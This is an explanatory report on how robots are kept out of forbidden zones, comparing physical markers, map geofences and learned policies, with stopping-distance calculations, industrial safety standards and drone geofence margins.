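# Boundary markers and learned policies for keeping robots out of forbidden zones

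## What keeps a robot out of a forbidden zone?

Nearly all mobile robots have forbidden zones, which are areas they must not enter, permanently or for a time, such as a bedroom, a warehouse aisle during loading or the airspace around an airport. Engineers keep robots out in two broad ways. They can mark the boundary with something outside the part of the robot that chooses its movements, such as a magnetic strip, an infrared beacon, a traffic cone or a line on a digital map. This report calls these markers. Or they can train the robot on examples until it avoids certain places, which gives it a learned constraint.

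### One room, three solutions

In *New Maps Created without Prompt*, a post on the manufacturer's forum, the owner of a Tapo robot vacuum describes a typical forbidden zone, the room where their dog uses an indoor toilet pad (plz_help, 2026). Other households may want to keep a robot out of bedrooms and bathrooms for privacy, or off carpets that upset its navigation (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2019, *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*).

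The owner could have laid a magnetic strip across the doorway, which the robot would detect with a sensor and treat as a wall. This owner instead used the phone app to draw a no-go area on the robot's map of the home. This kind of boundary is called a geofence. The robot stores it as coordinates and compares them with its estimated position.

The remaining option is to train the robot's policy, the part that turns what it senses into actions, to avoid rooms with dog pads in them. Programmers can write a policy by hand ("if the magnet sensor fires, back up and turn"), but a learned policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs suit the examples. A vision-language-action model is a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Salimpour and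 Hazara (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, adapted several of these models to a wheeled robot. The models received a camera picture, the robot's own motion readings and a command such as "Move forward and avoid collision", and returned a forward speed and a turning speed.

| | Strip on the floor | Line on the map | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
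| Who declares the zone | The owner, at the doorway | The owner, in the app | The developer, through the choice of training examples |
| What the robot needs at the door | A working magnet sensor | A correct map and position | A view that resembles the training examples |
| Where the information sits | On the floor | In the map file | In the network's weights |
| Who can change it | Anyone who can lift the strip | Anyone with access to the app | Whoever can retrain the model |

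A boundary strip or a drawn line marks one room in one home, while a learned policy's weights hold a generalisation about a kind of room. The policy therefore helps an owner who never draws a line, but it is useless to one who wants the robot kept out of the study and allowed into a spare room that looks just like it.

### From the rule to the wheels

Every solution relies on the same four steps: someone declares the zone, the information reaches the robot, the policy picks an action, and the robot stops or turns.

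Robots now sense so much that it is easy to overlook that someone has to declare a zone forbidden. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a warehouse robot's sensors can detect a blocked aisle but not that the aisle is reserved for loading, or for how long. In a home, the doorway to the dog's room looks like any other doorway. With a trained policy, the person who supplies the rule may be a developer who has never seen the home.

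The robot detects the strip by contact, whereas the map gives it the boundary as geometry. Sprute and colleagues define a "virtual border" as a chain of points on the floor plan, a seed point that shows which side is off limits, and a probability that the robot should treat that side as occupied. Software writes the border into the robot's map, a grid of cells marked free, occupied or unknown, and the robot then plans around the forbidden cells as it would around furniture. In their experiments the probability was always 100%, though they suggest that 75% could one day mean "avoid this area unless necessary". They also criticize sketching zones on a map, because people are poor at matching points on the map to points on the floor.

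Marking a forbidden zone correctly on a robot's map does not guarantee that the robot will stay out. Chae and colleagues worked with Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation system that assigns a cost to each map cell. They gave forbidden cells the cost of a solid obstacle, and the planner that draws the overall route went around them. But the controller that steers the robot from moment to moment did not receive those costs, so in their set-up the zone shaped the route but did not strictly limit the robot's motion.

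The robot also has to stop or turn in time. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a robot can be inside its permitted area but already moving too fast to stay there. Learned policies can also fail to stop when told to. Szvoren, Kanoulas and Tuptuk (2026), in *Green for Go, Red for No*, tested OmniVLA, a vision-language-action model for navigation, on recordings from a four-legged robot. When the instruction was "stop", the model never produced a path of zero length and kept predicting forward motion. The researchers suspect that its training data had no examples of standing still. They tested only one indoor episode, so the result may not generalize, but it shows that a policy can lack the action that a clear instruction calls for.

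Aviation engineers at NASA broke the problem down in much the same way. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, proposes that a drone geofence should have valid boundary data and an accurate position, detect a coming violation early enough to act, and have a reliable means of avoiding it.

### Where the two methods overlap

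A marker works only on robots built to obey it. iRobot sells a small infrared beacon called a Virtual Wall. According to iRobot's *Overview of the Virtual Wall®*, the Roomba i7 responds to the beacon and the Roomba j7 does not. An owner who replaces an i7 with a j7 and leaves the beacon in the doorway has no barrier, even though the beacon looks the same. Magnetic strips and digital markers have the same weakness. In a Roborock forum thread, *S5 Max stops cleaning after "strong magnetic field detected"*, a staff member wrote in 2021 that the company's S7 did not detect magnetic fields, unlike its other models at the time. In Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, the developer draws the zone as an image laid over the map and has to enable a separate plugin that reads it.

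Conversely, a learned constraint often needs a marker to react to. Training can teach a robot to turn back at a particular sight, which may well be a cone, a strip of tape or a no-entry sign. Such objects fall between the two methods, because the marker is a physical object that anyone can move, but the robot's learned response to it is stored in the policy's weights.

A learned policy can attach almost any meaning to a marker. Szvoren and colleagues coloured the camera image before the model received it, green for floor and red for walls, furniture and stairs, and in one condition added a sentence telling the model to avoid the red. The predicted paths came closer to the route the robot had taken, although much of the gain came from the paths being shorter. In Salimpour and Hazara's benchmark, by contrast, one task is "Follow the red line", and another sends the robot to a cone. A policy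 trained on those tasks has learned to approach cones, which road crews use to keep vehicles away. The meaning of a magnetic strip doesn't vary in this way, because the programmer has fixed the robot's response in advance.

Salimpour and Hazara also found that changing the target object generally reduced the models' performance more than changing the scene or camera view. They tested navigation towards objects. If avoidance works similarly, a policy that keeps a robot out of zones marked with cones might still work in a new building but fail when the zone is marked with tape.

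Another way to combine a learned policy with an explicit boundary is to add a safety filter, a separate program that checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks those that would break a constraint. The boundary stays in a form that people can read and edit.

### How boundaries fail

A boundary can be keep-out, enclosing the places a robot must avoid, or keep-in, enclosing the only places it may go. The choice matters most for places nobody thought about, because only a keep-in boundary closes them to the robot. Dill and colleagues' drone system, Safeguard, accepts one keep-in region per flight and any number of keep-out regions inside it.

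When a boundary system breaks, it can fail open, so that the robot carries on as if there were no boundary, or fail closed, so that the robot stops. Similarly, some electric door bolts unlock when the power fails and others lock.

After more than six months without trouble, the Tapo vacuum began a new map, although its owner had locked the old one, and the no-go area did not carry over. Instead of stopping, the robot drove into the dog's room, tried to suck up the pad and ran over faeces. TP-Link, which makes the Tapo, replied that a moved charging dock or altered surroundings could have made the robot lose its position and then its map. One forum post cannot show how common this is, but other manufacturers describe similar behaviour. Samsung's *What to do when the Jet Bot cannot find a room* says that the robot may then clean all areas instead of following the saved map. Eufy's *What is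 the difference between "No-go Zone / Virtual Wall" and boundary strips?* says that a changed environment can invalidate the map and disable its no-go zones, and advises owners to put magnetic strips around fireplaces and other dangerous areas.

The Tapo owner asked whether the vacuum could stop and request confirmation before making a new map. That would be failing closed, and the robot would sometimes have to wait for its owner. Waiting is a minor drawback for a vacuum, but a more serious one for machines that cannot safely stand still. Gao and colleagues give the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls.

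A boundary can fail even when nothing is broken. A missed boundary is a real one that the robot does not detect. Vorwerk's *Why does my robot vacuum cleaner cross over the magnetic strip* gives two causes. The robot's brush can push a short piece of strip aside, and a thick carpet on top of the strip can hold the sensors too far from the magnet. A false alarm is a reaction to a boundary that nobody set. The Roborock thread describes an S5 Max that kept halting because it detected a strong magnetic field, and another owner in the thread wanted to override the detection. Designers can usually trade one error for the other by making detection more or less sensitive.

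A learned policy can make both errors, but it seldom fails the way a lost map does. It outputs a movement for every image, familiar or not, so the robot may never have a chance to detect that it has lost its constraint.

In spoofing, an attacker feeds the robot a false signal so that it misses a real boundary or obeys a false one. The US standards institute NIST defines spoofing to include sending false or delayed satellite-navigation signals to shift a device's computed position, which would defeat a geofence without changing the boundary data. An attacker could also work without electronics, by laying magnetic tape across a hallway to stop a robot that treats magnetic strips as boundaries.

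### What to measure

The obvious measure is the number of times a robot enters a forbidden zone, but that count means little without knowing how many times the robot approached the boundary or how many hours it ran nearby. Suppose the chance of an entry on each approach is *p*. The chance of *n* clean approaches in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest entry rate that is still plausible after a clean record, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Gao and colleagues work this out for robot trials in general, and after 50 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

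For example, if the Tapo vacuum passed the dog's room once a day, it made about 180 approaches without entering in six months, which is compatible with an entry rate of up to 1.7%. Evidence for a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such approaches, or more than eight years at that pace. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes independent trials, and a moved dock can spoil every later run.

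Zone entries need to be measured alongside something else, because a robot that never moves will never enter a forbidden zone. Counting false stops, where the robot halts although there is no boundary, shows how much its caution interferes with its work. *NORM-Nav* (2026), a study of robots that follow plain-language rules about where to drive, counts a run as successful only if the robot reaches its goal and fully complies with the instruction. An idle robot therefore fails, but the score alone does not show whether a robot failed because it got lost or because it drove through the forbidden area.

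Many zones are temporary, so the time needed to add or lift one also matters. An owner can pick up a strip in seconds. Chae and colleagues let a warehouse operator type a sentence such as "avoid Zone A for the next thirty minutes", which a language model converted into a map restriction that expired by itself. The four models they tried took 1.7 to 3.0 seconds on average. With 150 test commands per model, the system accepted 40 wrong conversions across the four models, and six of those left out a keep-out zone or a person-avoidance rule that the operator had requested. A rule that exists only in a policy's weights takes far longer to change. Salimpour and Hazara trained each of their models for 10,000 to 50,000 steps on a data-centre processor, but they were teaching general navigation, so the figure is only a rough guide to the training a single zone would need.

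Resistance to deception depends on what an attacker would need (bare hands to lift the strip, a radio transmitter, a printed sign) and how often the attempt works. Few researchers have tested both markers and learned constraints on the same robot, for this or any other measure, so most comparisons have to combine evidence from separate studies.

The last measure is whether an outsider can check compliance. An inspector can see the zone by looking at a strip or opening a map file. With Chae and colleagues' system, an operator could review the converted rule before the robot moves, and they recommend such a preview. Nobody can read a forbidden room off a network's weights, so an inspector has to drive the robot up to many doorways and count how often it enters. The 3/*n* rule limits what that count can establish. Even a readable zone needs driving tests, because the map in Chae and colleagues'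 system shows exactly what the route planner received, but the controller that steers the wheels received something else.

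## How do physical markers stop a robot, and when do they fail?

A physical marker gives off or reflects a signal, a sensor on the robot detects it, and software makes the robot stop or turn. When part of that chain fails, the result depends mostly on how the robot is designed to interpret no signal. If the signal means "forbidden", the robot treats a missing strip or a flat battery as open floor and drives on, whereas if the signal means "allowed", the same fault stops the robot. Most household markers mean "forbidden", so the robot keeps going when they fail, but the wire around a robot mower's lawn is an exception.

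### Strips, wires and infrared beams

A magnetic strip needs no power, but the robot can detect it only at very short range, so the sensor sits near the floor. Away from a small magnet, the field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so doubling the gap leaves about an eighth of the signal. A thick carpet can therefore keep the sensor from detecting the strip.

A marker must be well placed as well as detectable. *Robotic virtual boundaries* (Suvarna and Pong, 2020), a patent for the vacuum maker Neato, describes a boundary that ends short of the wall, so the robot goes round the end. A strip that is too short, out of place or missing lets the robot into the forbidden zone, while a stray magnetic field makes the robot detect a boundary where there is none.

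A robot mower's wire forms a closed loop around the lawn, and the charging station sends pulses of current through it. The current creates a magnetic field that points one way inside the loop and the opposite way outside. Coils in the mower detect the field, and its direction shows which side of the wire the mower is on. To protect a flower bed, the owner runs the wire out to the bed, around it, and then back right next to the outgoing stretch. The two stretches carry current in opposite directions, so their fields nearly cancel and the mower can cross them.

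If a spade cuts the wire or the station loses power, the pulses stop everywhere. A mower that needs them to run then stops too, so the system fails closed, but one cut anywhere halts work on the whole lawn. The wire can still fail to contain a mower on a wet slope, where the mower can detect the boundary and still slide across it.

An infrared beacon is a small lamp that shines an invisible beam across a doorway. The robot needs a receiver that can detect the beam from any direction, such as the one mounted on top of the robot in iRobot's patent *Restricting Movement of a Mobile Robot* (Williams, Lu and Johnson, 2019). The beam spreads as a cone, so the barrier widens with distance from the beacon. Suvarna and Pong note that iRobot's Lighthouse beacon can also serve as a gate, which lets the robot through once it has cleaned the near side. A flat battery or a bag left in front of the lamp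 removes the barrier without warning, unless the robot is programmed to stop when it fails to detect an expected beacon.

### Tags, printed codes and worn beacons

A floor tag is a chip with an antenna and usually no battery. A reader under the robot emits a radio field, which powers the tag, and the tag sends back a number. The robot then looks up the instruction for that number, which may be "stop" for one tag and "slow down" for another. A tag marks a point rather than a line, as a strip does, so closing an aisle takes a row of tags spaced more closely than the width the reader covers.

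Metal in the floor can weaken a tag's reply, and a heavy truck can crush the tag. If the robot only reacts to the tag numbers it receives, it will keep driving when a tag doesn't reply. On a fixed route, the designer can program the robot to stop when it misses an expected tag. For example, it can stop if it should reach tag 17 after four metres and has read nothing by then. This method also works for other markers, but only if the robot has a list of the markers it should find.

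Printed codes let the robot see a boundary before reaching it. Suvarna and Pong suggest a label on the doorjamb, such as a bar code, a QR code or a coloured strip. The label could also give a more specific instruction than "keep out", such as "clean this room but don't map it". Williams and colleagues tilt the robot's camera upwards to find stickers on the walls.

A camera can read a larger code from farther away. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a 10 cm code appears 30 pixels wide at two metres but only 15 at four metres, where each square in the pattern may be about two pixels wide. Glare, darkness, dirt, a steep viewing angle or a person in the way can also keep the camera from reading the code. A code that goes unread normally doesn't stop the robot, and anyone with a printer can make a false one. Robotaxis have similarly sometimes missed cones and closure signs.

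Ultra-wideband beacons measure distance with very short radio pulses. The robot sends a pulse, the beacon answers after a known delay, and the robot works out the distance from the remaining time:

distance = speed of light × (round-trip time − reply delay) / 2

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an error of one nanosecond in the round trip shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. Several fixed beacons can give the robot its position. A single beacon worn by a worker creates a circular forbidden zone that moves with the worker.

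Walls, metal shelves and the wearer's own body can block the direct path from a worn beacon to the receiver. The receiver may then pick up a reflection, which has travelled further, so the robot overestimates the distance. This error is dangerous because the worker is closer than the robot has calculated. A flat battery is worse, since the zone disappears. The robot can stop when it loses contact with a beacon it was tracking, but it cannot detect a visitor who never put one on. Worn beacons therefore make more sense as an addition to a sensor that detects people directly than as a replacement for it.

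### How much room a robot needs to stop

Even a marker that works perfectly only starts the stop. A robot moving at speed *v* travels *vt* during its reaction delay *t*, and then *v*²/(2*a*) while braking at a constant rate *a*. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.06 m | 0.045 m | about 0.1 m |
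| 0.6 m/s | 0.12 m | 0.18 m | 0.3 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.7 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.24 m | 0.72 m | about 1 m |

A sensor that detects a marker only from directly above gives no advance warning, so all of this travel happens past the marker. Any part of the robot ahead of the sensor goes even further. If a vacuum moves at 0.3 m/s and its sensor sits 5 cm behind the front edge, the front ends up about 15 cm beyond the strip. At 1 m/s, it would end up 75 cm beyond. A slippery floor that halves the deceleration would raise that to 1.25 m.

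Speed also affects whether the robot detects the strip. A sensor that takes 20 readings a second moves 5 cm between readings at 1 m/s, but only 1.5 cm at 0.3 m/s. If the detectable field is 3 cm wide, the faster robot can pass over it between two readings.

A marker that a robot can sense only from directly above is enough if the sensor reads often enough to detect the marker and the free floor beyond it is at least as long as the robot's stopping distance plus its overhang in front of the sensor. A household vacuum usually meets these conditions at a bedroom door. A warehouse robot moving at 1 m/s meets them only if someone lays the strip most of a metre before the real boundary. Otherwise it needs an earlier marker that slows it down, or one it can detect from further away.

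When a worker wears the beacon, the zone's radius must also account for the worker's movement. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop from 1 m/s. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 m in that time, so the zone needs a radius of at least 2.5 m, before any allowance for errors in the measured distance.

### Markers that the robot remembers

Some designs need the physical marker only once. Suvarna and Pong describe a mapping run in which the robot detects a strip or beacon and records its location. The owner can then remove the marker or move it to the next doorway during the same run. Williams and colleagues also store the barrier on the map, but the map's cells are 5 to 50 cm across, which limits how precisely the robot can record a line.

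Another of their designs uses the robot itself as the marker. The owner sets it down in a doorway and presses a button, and the software draws a barrier along the robot's back edge. Lights on the robot can show where the barrier will run.

A robot that remembers where a strip was can still stay out of the forbidden zone if somebody later kicks the strip aside. However, Suvarna and Pong state that this works only if the robot can locate itself on the earlier map, and the Tapo vacuum showed what can happen when a map is lost.

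Their patent also lets the robot correct the boundary. The robot can extend a line to the nearest wall, which closes the gap described above. It can also move a line closer to an obstacle if it finds room, in some versions without the owner's approval. That helps if the owner drew the line carelessly, but it is a poor idea if the owner left a wide margin on purpose, say around a vase on an unsteady stand. The robot can measure the free space, but it can't tell why the owner left it.

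### Sprute's experiments on teaching a border

Strips and beacons limit the shapes an owner can mark. A beacon blocks a straight line. It also needs power and gets in the way, while a strip has to stay on the floor. Sprute's group in Germany looked for ways to let people without robotics training mark any shape, and tested three methods in the same 6.1 by 3.5 metre laboratory.

In *A Framework for Interactive Teaching of Virtual Borders to Mobile Robots* (2017), Sprute, Rasch and colleagues began with a 10 cm cube covered in printed codes. A person holds the cube in front of a small wheeled robot, and the robot follows it. Showing a different code starts recording the robot's path, which becomes the border. A third code ends the recording, and the person turns the robot to face the side it should avoid.

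The software then combines two grids. One is the existing map, and the other holds a 1 for every newly forbidden cell and a 0 for every other cell. For each cell it keeps the larger value:

new map = max(existing map, border map)

A cell that was already a wall stays a wall, and a free cell becomes an obstacle if the new border forbids it. Teaching a new border therefore cannot erase a real wall by accident, but it cannot remove an old border either.

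*This Far, No Further* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) replaced the cube with a laser pointer in the next version. The robot follows the red spot on the floor, and the user switches between steps with flashes of light or with buttons on the robot, which are there because the robot can misread the flashes in some lighting conditions. This version accepts an open line as well as a closed shape. The software extends both ends of the line until it divides the map, and the last position of the laser spot selects the forbidden side. An owner can close off half a room with one short line, but if the last spot is on the wrong side, the wrong half will be forbidden.

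*Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) uses a tablet with a depth camera. The user points the tablet at the floor and selects the corners of the zone, so the robot doesn't have to drive along the border. The screen shows the border drawn over the live picture.

Fifteen people with little knowledge of robotics, aged 16 to 56, used all three methods in random order to mark a carpet of 2 by 1.25 metres. In a separate test, one practised user traced ten borders, from 4 to 13 metres long, five times with each method. The researchers scored accuracy by dividing the area shared by the marked and correct zones by the total area the two covered together.

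| | Fifteen first-time users | One practised user |
|---|---|---|
| Printed-code cube | 65.5%, 129 s | 86.6%, 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4%, 112 s | 84.6%, 79 s |
| Tablet | 68.5%, 40 s | 85.3%, 27 s |

The three methods were about equally accurate, but the tablet was roughly three times as fast. The 13-metre border took 50 seconds with the tablet, 152 with the laser pointer and 164 with the cube. The last two are slower because the user has to wait for the robot. Sprute and colleagues attribute the practised user's better scores to experience. This is plausible, but the practised user also traced different shapes, with small marks on the floor to follow, so the difference may not be due to experience alone.

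A score of about two-thirds is worse than it may sound. A zone marked around a carpet with an even margin would get that score if it extended 17 cm too far on every side, which would merely leave some floor dirty, or if it fell 14 cm short on every side, in which case the robot could drive onto the carpet. The score alone doesn't show which error occurred.

Reported accuracy also depends on which cells are counted. The original cube study reported 97.9% accuracy because it counted every matching cell in the map, including walls and floor that were never in question. Sprute and colleagues later rescored those results on the zone alone and got 86.6%.

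None of the three studies measured how often a robot crossed a finished border. The laser-pointer and tablet papers each show one planned route that crosses the carpet before teaching and goes around it afterwards. By the formula for clean runs given earlier, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence of how reliably a robot stays out of a zone, though they are good evidence of how quickly and accurately people can mark one.

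In a 2019 study, Sprute and colleagues added fixed cameras in a smart home, which could see the laser spot when the robot's own camera could not. They found that this made teaching significantly faster than with the robot alone and improved users' experience.

### What industrial standards accept

Factories and warehouses use much heavier machines. The main international standard for them is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. Much of it is about keeping people safe from trucks rather than keeping trucks out of places. In a "restricted" zone, for example, trucks can work freely, but only trained staff may enter. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* explains that no people may be present in a confined zone.

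Some boundaries serve both aims. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a guide by a German testing company, includes truck access to and from the confined zone in its diagram of protective measures. A truck that leaves such a zone unexpectedly could drive into an area full of people.

The standard assigns many safety functions a minimum "performance level" from a to e, with e the most demanding. A machine designer works out the level from how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Pilz's *Safety on Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a white paper from a maker of safety equipment, lists these examples:

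| Safety function | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Braking control | d |
| Detecting people | d |
| Emergency stop | d |
| Detecting excess speed | c |
| Load handling | b |

TÜV Rheinland notes that the 2020 edition sets no required reliability level for steering. It does set one for braking, so a marker meant to make a truck turn away relies on a function with no required level. Pilz likewise describes a truck whose obstacle avoidance is not safety-rated. Ordinary software may steer the truck around a person, but a separate safety system has to be able to stop it. A border that exists only in the route planner's map, like the ones in Sprute's experiments, would also not be safety-rated and would need a separate system that could stop the vehicle.

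The standard's speed limits also depend on whether the truck's detection of people is active. In TÜV Rheinland's extract, a truck with more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead may travel at its rated speed while detection is active. If detection is muted, the limit drops to 0.3 m/s, the speed at which the example robot above needs only 10 cm to stop. Pilz gives a limit of 1.2 m/s, with extra warnings and signs, for a truck passing between 10 and 50 cm from a wall.

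An older European standard, EN 1525, only required the detection system to generate a signal that enabled the truck to stop. ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, so an assessor has to examine the sensor and the brakes together. Markers should be tested the same way, because a strip that triggers the right signal 10 cm before a staircase won't protect a truck that needs 70 cm to stop.

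Level d corresponds to an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Driving tests alone can't demonstrate that, because by the 3/*n* rule they would have to run for three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of components, the use of duplicate parts and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. A system with a single magnetic sensor is poor at detecting its own faults, because a dead sensor gives the same reading as a clear floor. Driving the truck over a known magnet at the start of each shift would expose a dead sensor.

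Such a calculation covers the machine better than its surroundings. A truck whose electronics meet level d will still cross a boundary if a cleaner has rolled up the strip. ISO 3691-4 therefore has a mandatory annex on preparing the zones where trucks operate, and Pilz warns that undetectable objects or a poor floor can reduce the equipment's protection. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the current edition, does not cover the additional hazards of working in strong magnetic fields, so a factory that wants to use magnetic markers near such fields has to assess that risk separately.

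The same draft excludes trucks intended for public zones and refers readers to ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. The ISO (2014) edition lists "Limits to operational spaces" among its requirements for safety-related control systems. Staying inside a boundary can therefore be a safety function for a service robot, and the marker, sensor and stop must all be reliable enough for that role.

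## How does a geofence work, and how accurate is it?

A geofence has no physical marker for a robot to detect, so the robot will misplace the boundary if the stored coordinates or its estimated position are wrong. The robot also needs room to stop. For a drone flying at 10 m/s, the allowances for these errors and for stopping add up to almost 24 metres, which is wider than most gardens.

### From a position to a decision

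Suppose a drone must stay out of a garden, and it stores the coordinates of the garden's four corners. Its software repeatedly estimates the drone's position, checks whether that position is inside the garden, and computes the distance to the nearest edge. Depending on the result, the drone flies on, warns its pilot, brakes, or lands.

Software usually checks whether a drone is inside the garden by ray casting. It draws an imaginary line from the drone in one direction and counts the edges of the garden that the line crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside, and an even number (including zero) means it is outside. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) also describes a test that needs less computation, which encloses the zone in a circle and checks whether the drone's distance from the centre is less than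 the radius. Circles fit most places badly, and the smallest circle around a garden of 10 by 15 metres covers 70% more ground than the garden.

Ray casting can fail in some cases, such as when the line passes exactly through a corner. The line touches two edges there, and software that counts both, or neither, can give the wrong answer about whether the drone is inside the boundary. Dill and colleagues therefore proved that the edge-crossing function in Safeguard, NASA's geofencing system, is correct. Computers round numbers, so the code can still disagree with the proof. The team ran the software on 500 polygons, with 200 test points each, and checked that any disagreement occurred only very close to an edge.

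To find the distance from the drone at *P* to an edge between corners *A* and *B*, the software first locates the nearest point on that edge:

*s* = ((*P* − *A*) · (*B* − *A*)) / |*B* − *A*|², limited to the range 0 to 1

distance = |*P* − (*A* + *s*(*B* − *A*))|

Here *s* is 0 at corner *A* and 1 at corner *B*. The software repeats this for every edge and keeps the smallest distance. It must first convert latitude and longitude to metres, because a degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator but only 69 km in London.

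A geofence check needs little computing power, but it takes time. Vagal and colleagues measured about 0.27 seconds per check on a drone that cost less than $500. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 2.7 metres in that time.

Geofencing products differ most in how they respond at the boundary. According to *Geofences*, a help page from the drone-mapping software company DroneDeploy, DJI's docked drones slow down near a boundary and fly home if their planned route would cross it. DroneDeploy's Android app warns the pilot before take-off, but nothing enforces the boundary in flight. The drone maker DeltaQuad lets owners choose between several responses, including no action. The default response is to hold position, but DeltaQuad's *Geofence Failsafe Trigger* lists the radius and altitude limits as disabled by default, so a new owner has no fence of this kind until they set one.

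### Finding the position

Outdoors, a receiver calculates its distance from at least four satellites by measuring how long their signals take to arrive. Three distances would fix its position if its clock were perfect, and the fourth lets it correct for the clock's error. A signal that bounces off a building arrives late, so the receiver overestimates its distance to that satellite and gets its own position wrong.

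With a clear view of the sky, satellite position errors are a few metres. In the field tests for *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations* (2025), the horizontal error of small drones averaged about 1.5 m and reached about 4.2 m. Azeem, Tareen and Ullah (2026), in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing*, report a precision better than 2 m at two sites with a cheap receiver. This doesn't establish accuracy, because readings can agree closely with one another and all be wrong, and the paper describes no comparison with a surveyed point. Its more useful figure is the system's response time of 1.033 seconds. One second of that was the wait for the next satellite reading, because the receiver updated only once a second.

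How a receiver is mounted can matter as much as which receiver is used. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) moved the antennas from a tray under their drone to its upper deck and reported, in *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, that position error fell by "approximately 500%". An error can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably meant that it had been five or six times as large with the antennas on the tray.

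Walls weaken satellite signals too much for indoor navigation, so most indoor robots use a map. The robot estimates how far it has moved from the turning of its wheels, predicts what its laser or camera should detect from there, and adjusts the estimate until the prediction fits the measurements. This can locate a vacuum to within a few centimetres, but it can also place the vacuum in the wrong room, for example when two bedrooms have the same shape or someone has moved the sofa. Indoor positions therefore tend to be either very accurate or useless, while satellite positions are usually mediocre.

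### How far outside the zone the line must be

The margin is the stopping distance worked out earlier for ground robots plus an allowance for position error:

margin = *zσ* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Speed, delay and deceleration are *v*, *t* and *a*, as before. *σ* is the standard error of the position in the direction of the zone, and *z* depends on how often the designer will accept a miss. An error matters only if it leaves the drone closer to the zone than its estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 standard errors in that direction, so *z* is 3.09 for a designer who accepts one miss in 1,000.

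For a drone at 10 m/s with a standard error of 2 m, the position term is 3.09 × 2, or about 6.2 m. Half a second of delay adds 5 m, and braking at 4 m/s² adds 100/8, or 12.5 m. The total is 23.7 m. With the other values unchanged, the margin depends on speed as follows:

| Speed | Position error | Delay | Braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 6.2 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 7.7 m |
| 5 m/s | 6.2 m | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 11.8 m |
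| 10 m/s | 6.2 m | 5.0 m | 12.5 m | 23.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 6.2 m | 10.0 m | 50.0 m | 66.2 m |

Slowing the drone reduces the margin more than a better receiver would. At 10 m/s, perfect positioning would cut the margin by about 6 m, but halving the speed would cut it by 12 m. Slow position updates also increase the margin, which grows to 29 m at 10 m/s with the one-second delay that Azeem and colleagues measured.

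A standard error of 2 m is slightly too high for open country. If the 1.5 m average from the 2025 field tests came from normal errors of equal size in every direction, the standard error in any one direction would be about 1.2 m and the position term would fall to 3.7 m. Near buildings, the estimate could easily be too low, because reflections produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. In theory, with a 2 m standard error, a miss rate of one in a million adds only another 3.3 m to the position term, but that figure is unreliable in a city street.

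German regulators include more terms in the margin. The *Glossary* on dipul, the German government's platform for drone operators, adds up the satellite error, the position-holding error, the map error, the reaction distance and the distance for an emergency manoeuvre. The position-holding error is how far the drone strays from where its autopilot tells it to stay, for instance in wind. The map error is how far the boundary in the data is from its true position, which no receiver can correct. Allowing, say, 3 m for holding position, 1 m for the map and a full second to react would raise the margin in the example from 24 to 33 m.

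### What the margin does to one garden

An extra 24 metres hardly matters around an airport, but around a garden of 10 by 15 metres it enlarges the closed area from 150 m² to about 3,100 m², 21 times the garden's size. In a terrace of identical plots, the fence would close the two neighbouring gardens on each side and part of a third. A speed limit of 2 m/s would shrink the closed area to about 720 m², which still includes most of the garden next door.

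Keeping a drone inside a garden is even harder. A satellite geofence with these errors can't do it in this 10 m wide garden at a miss rate of one in 1,000, however slowly the drone flies. Even a hovering drone needs 6.2 m on each side for position error alone, or 12.4 m in all. At 10 m/s, the garden would have to be more than 47 m wide to leave the drone any room to fly.

Vagal and colleagues computed 1,309 geofences from map data with a method that follows the shapes of buildings and land more closely than automatically drawn polygons do. This removes wasted space inside the outline, but a margin still has to be added around it. They note that in cities, the margins around neighbouring zones can merge and cut a drone off from its destination.

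### Safeguard and its three boundaries

A geofence with a single boundary must either react early, which interrupts harmless flights, or react late, which leaves no second chance. Safeguard uses three boundaries, which Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *SAFEGUARD Progress and Test Results for A Reliable Independent On-board Safety Net*. The hard boundary is the edge of the forbidden zone. The termination boundary lies at a distance *ε* from it, where *ε* is the farthest the drone could travel after its motors lose power. The warning boundary lies farther out, at *ε* multiplied by a factor greater than one that the operator chooses. The system recalculates *ε* in flight, so both buffers grow as the drone speeds up.

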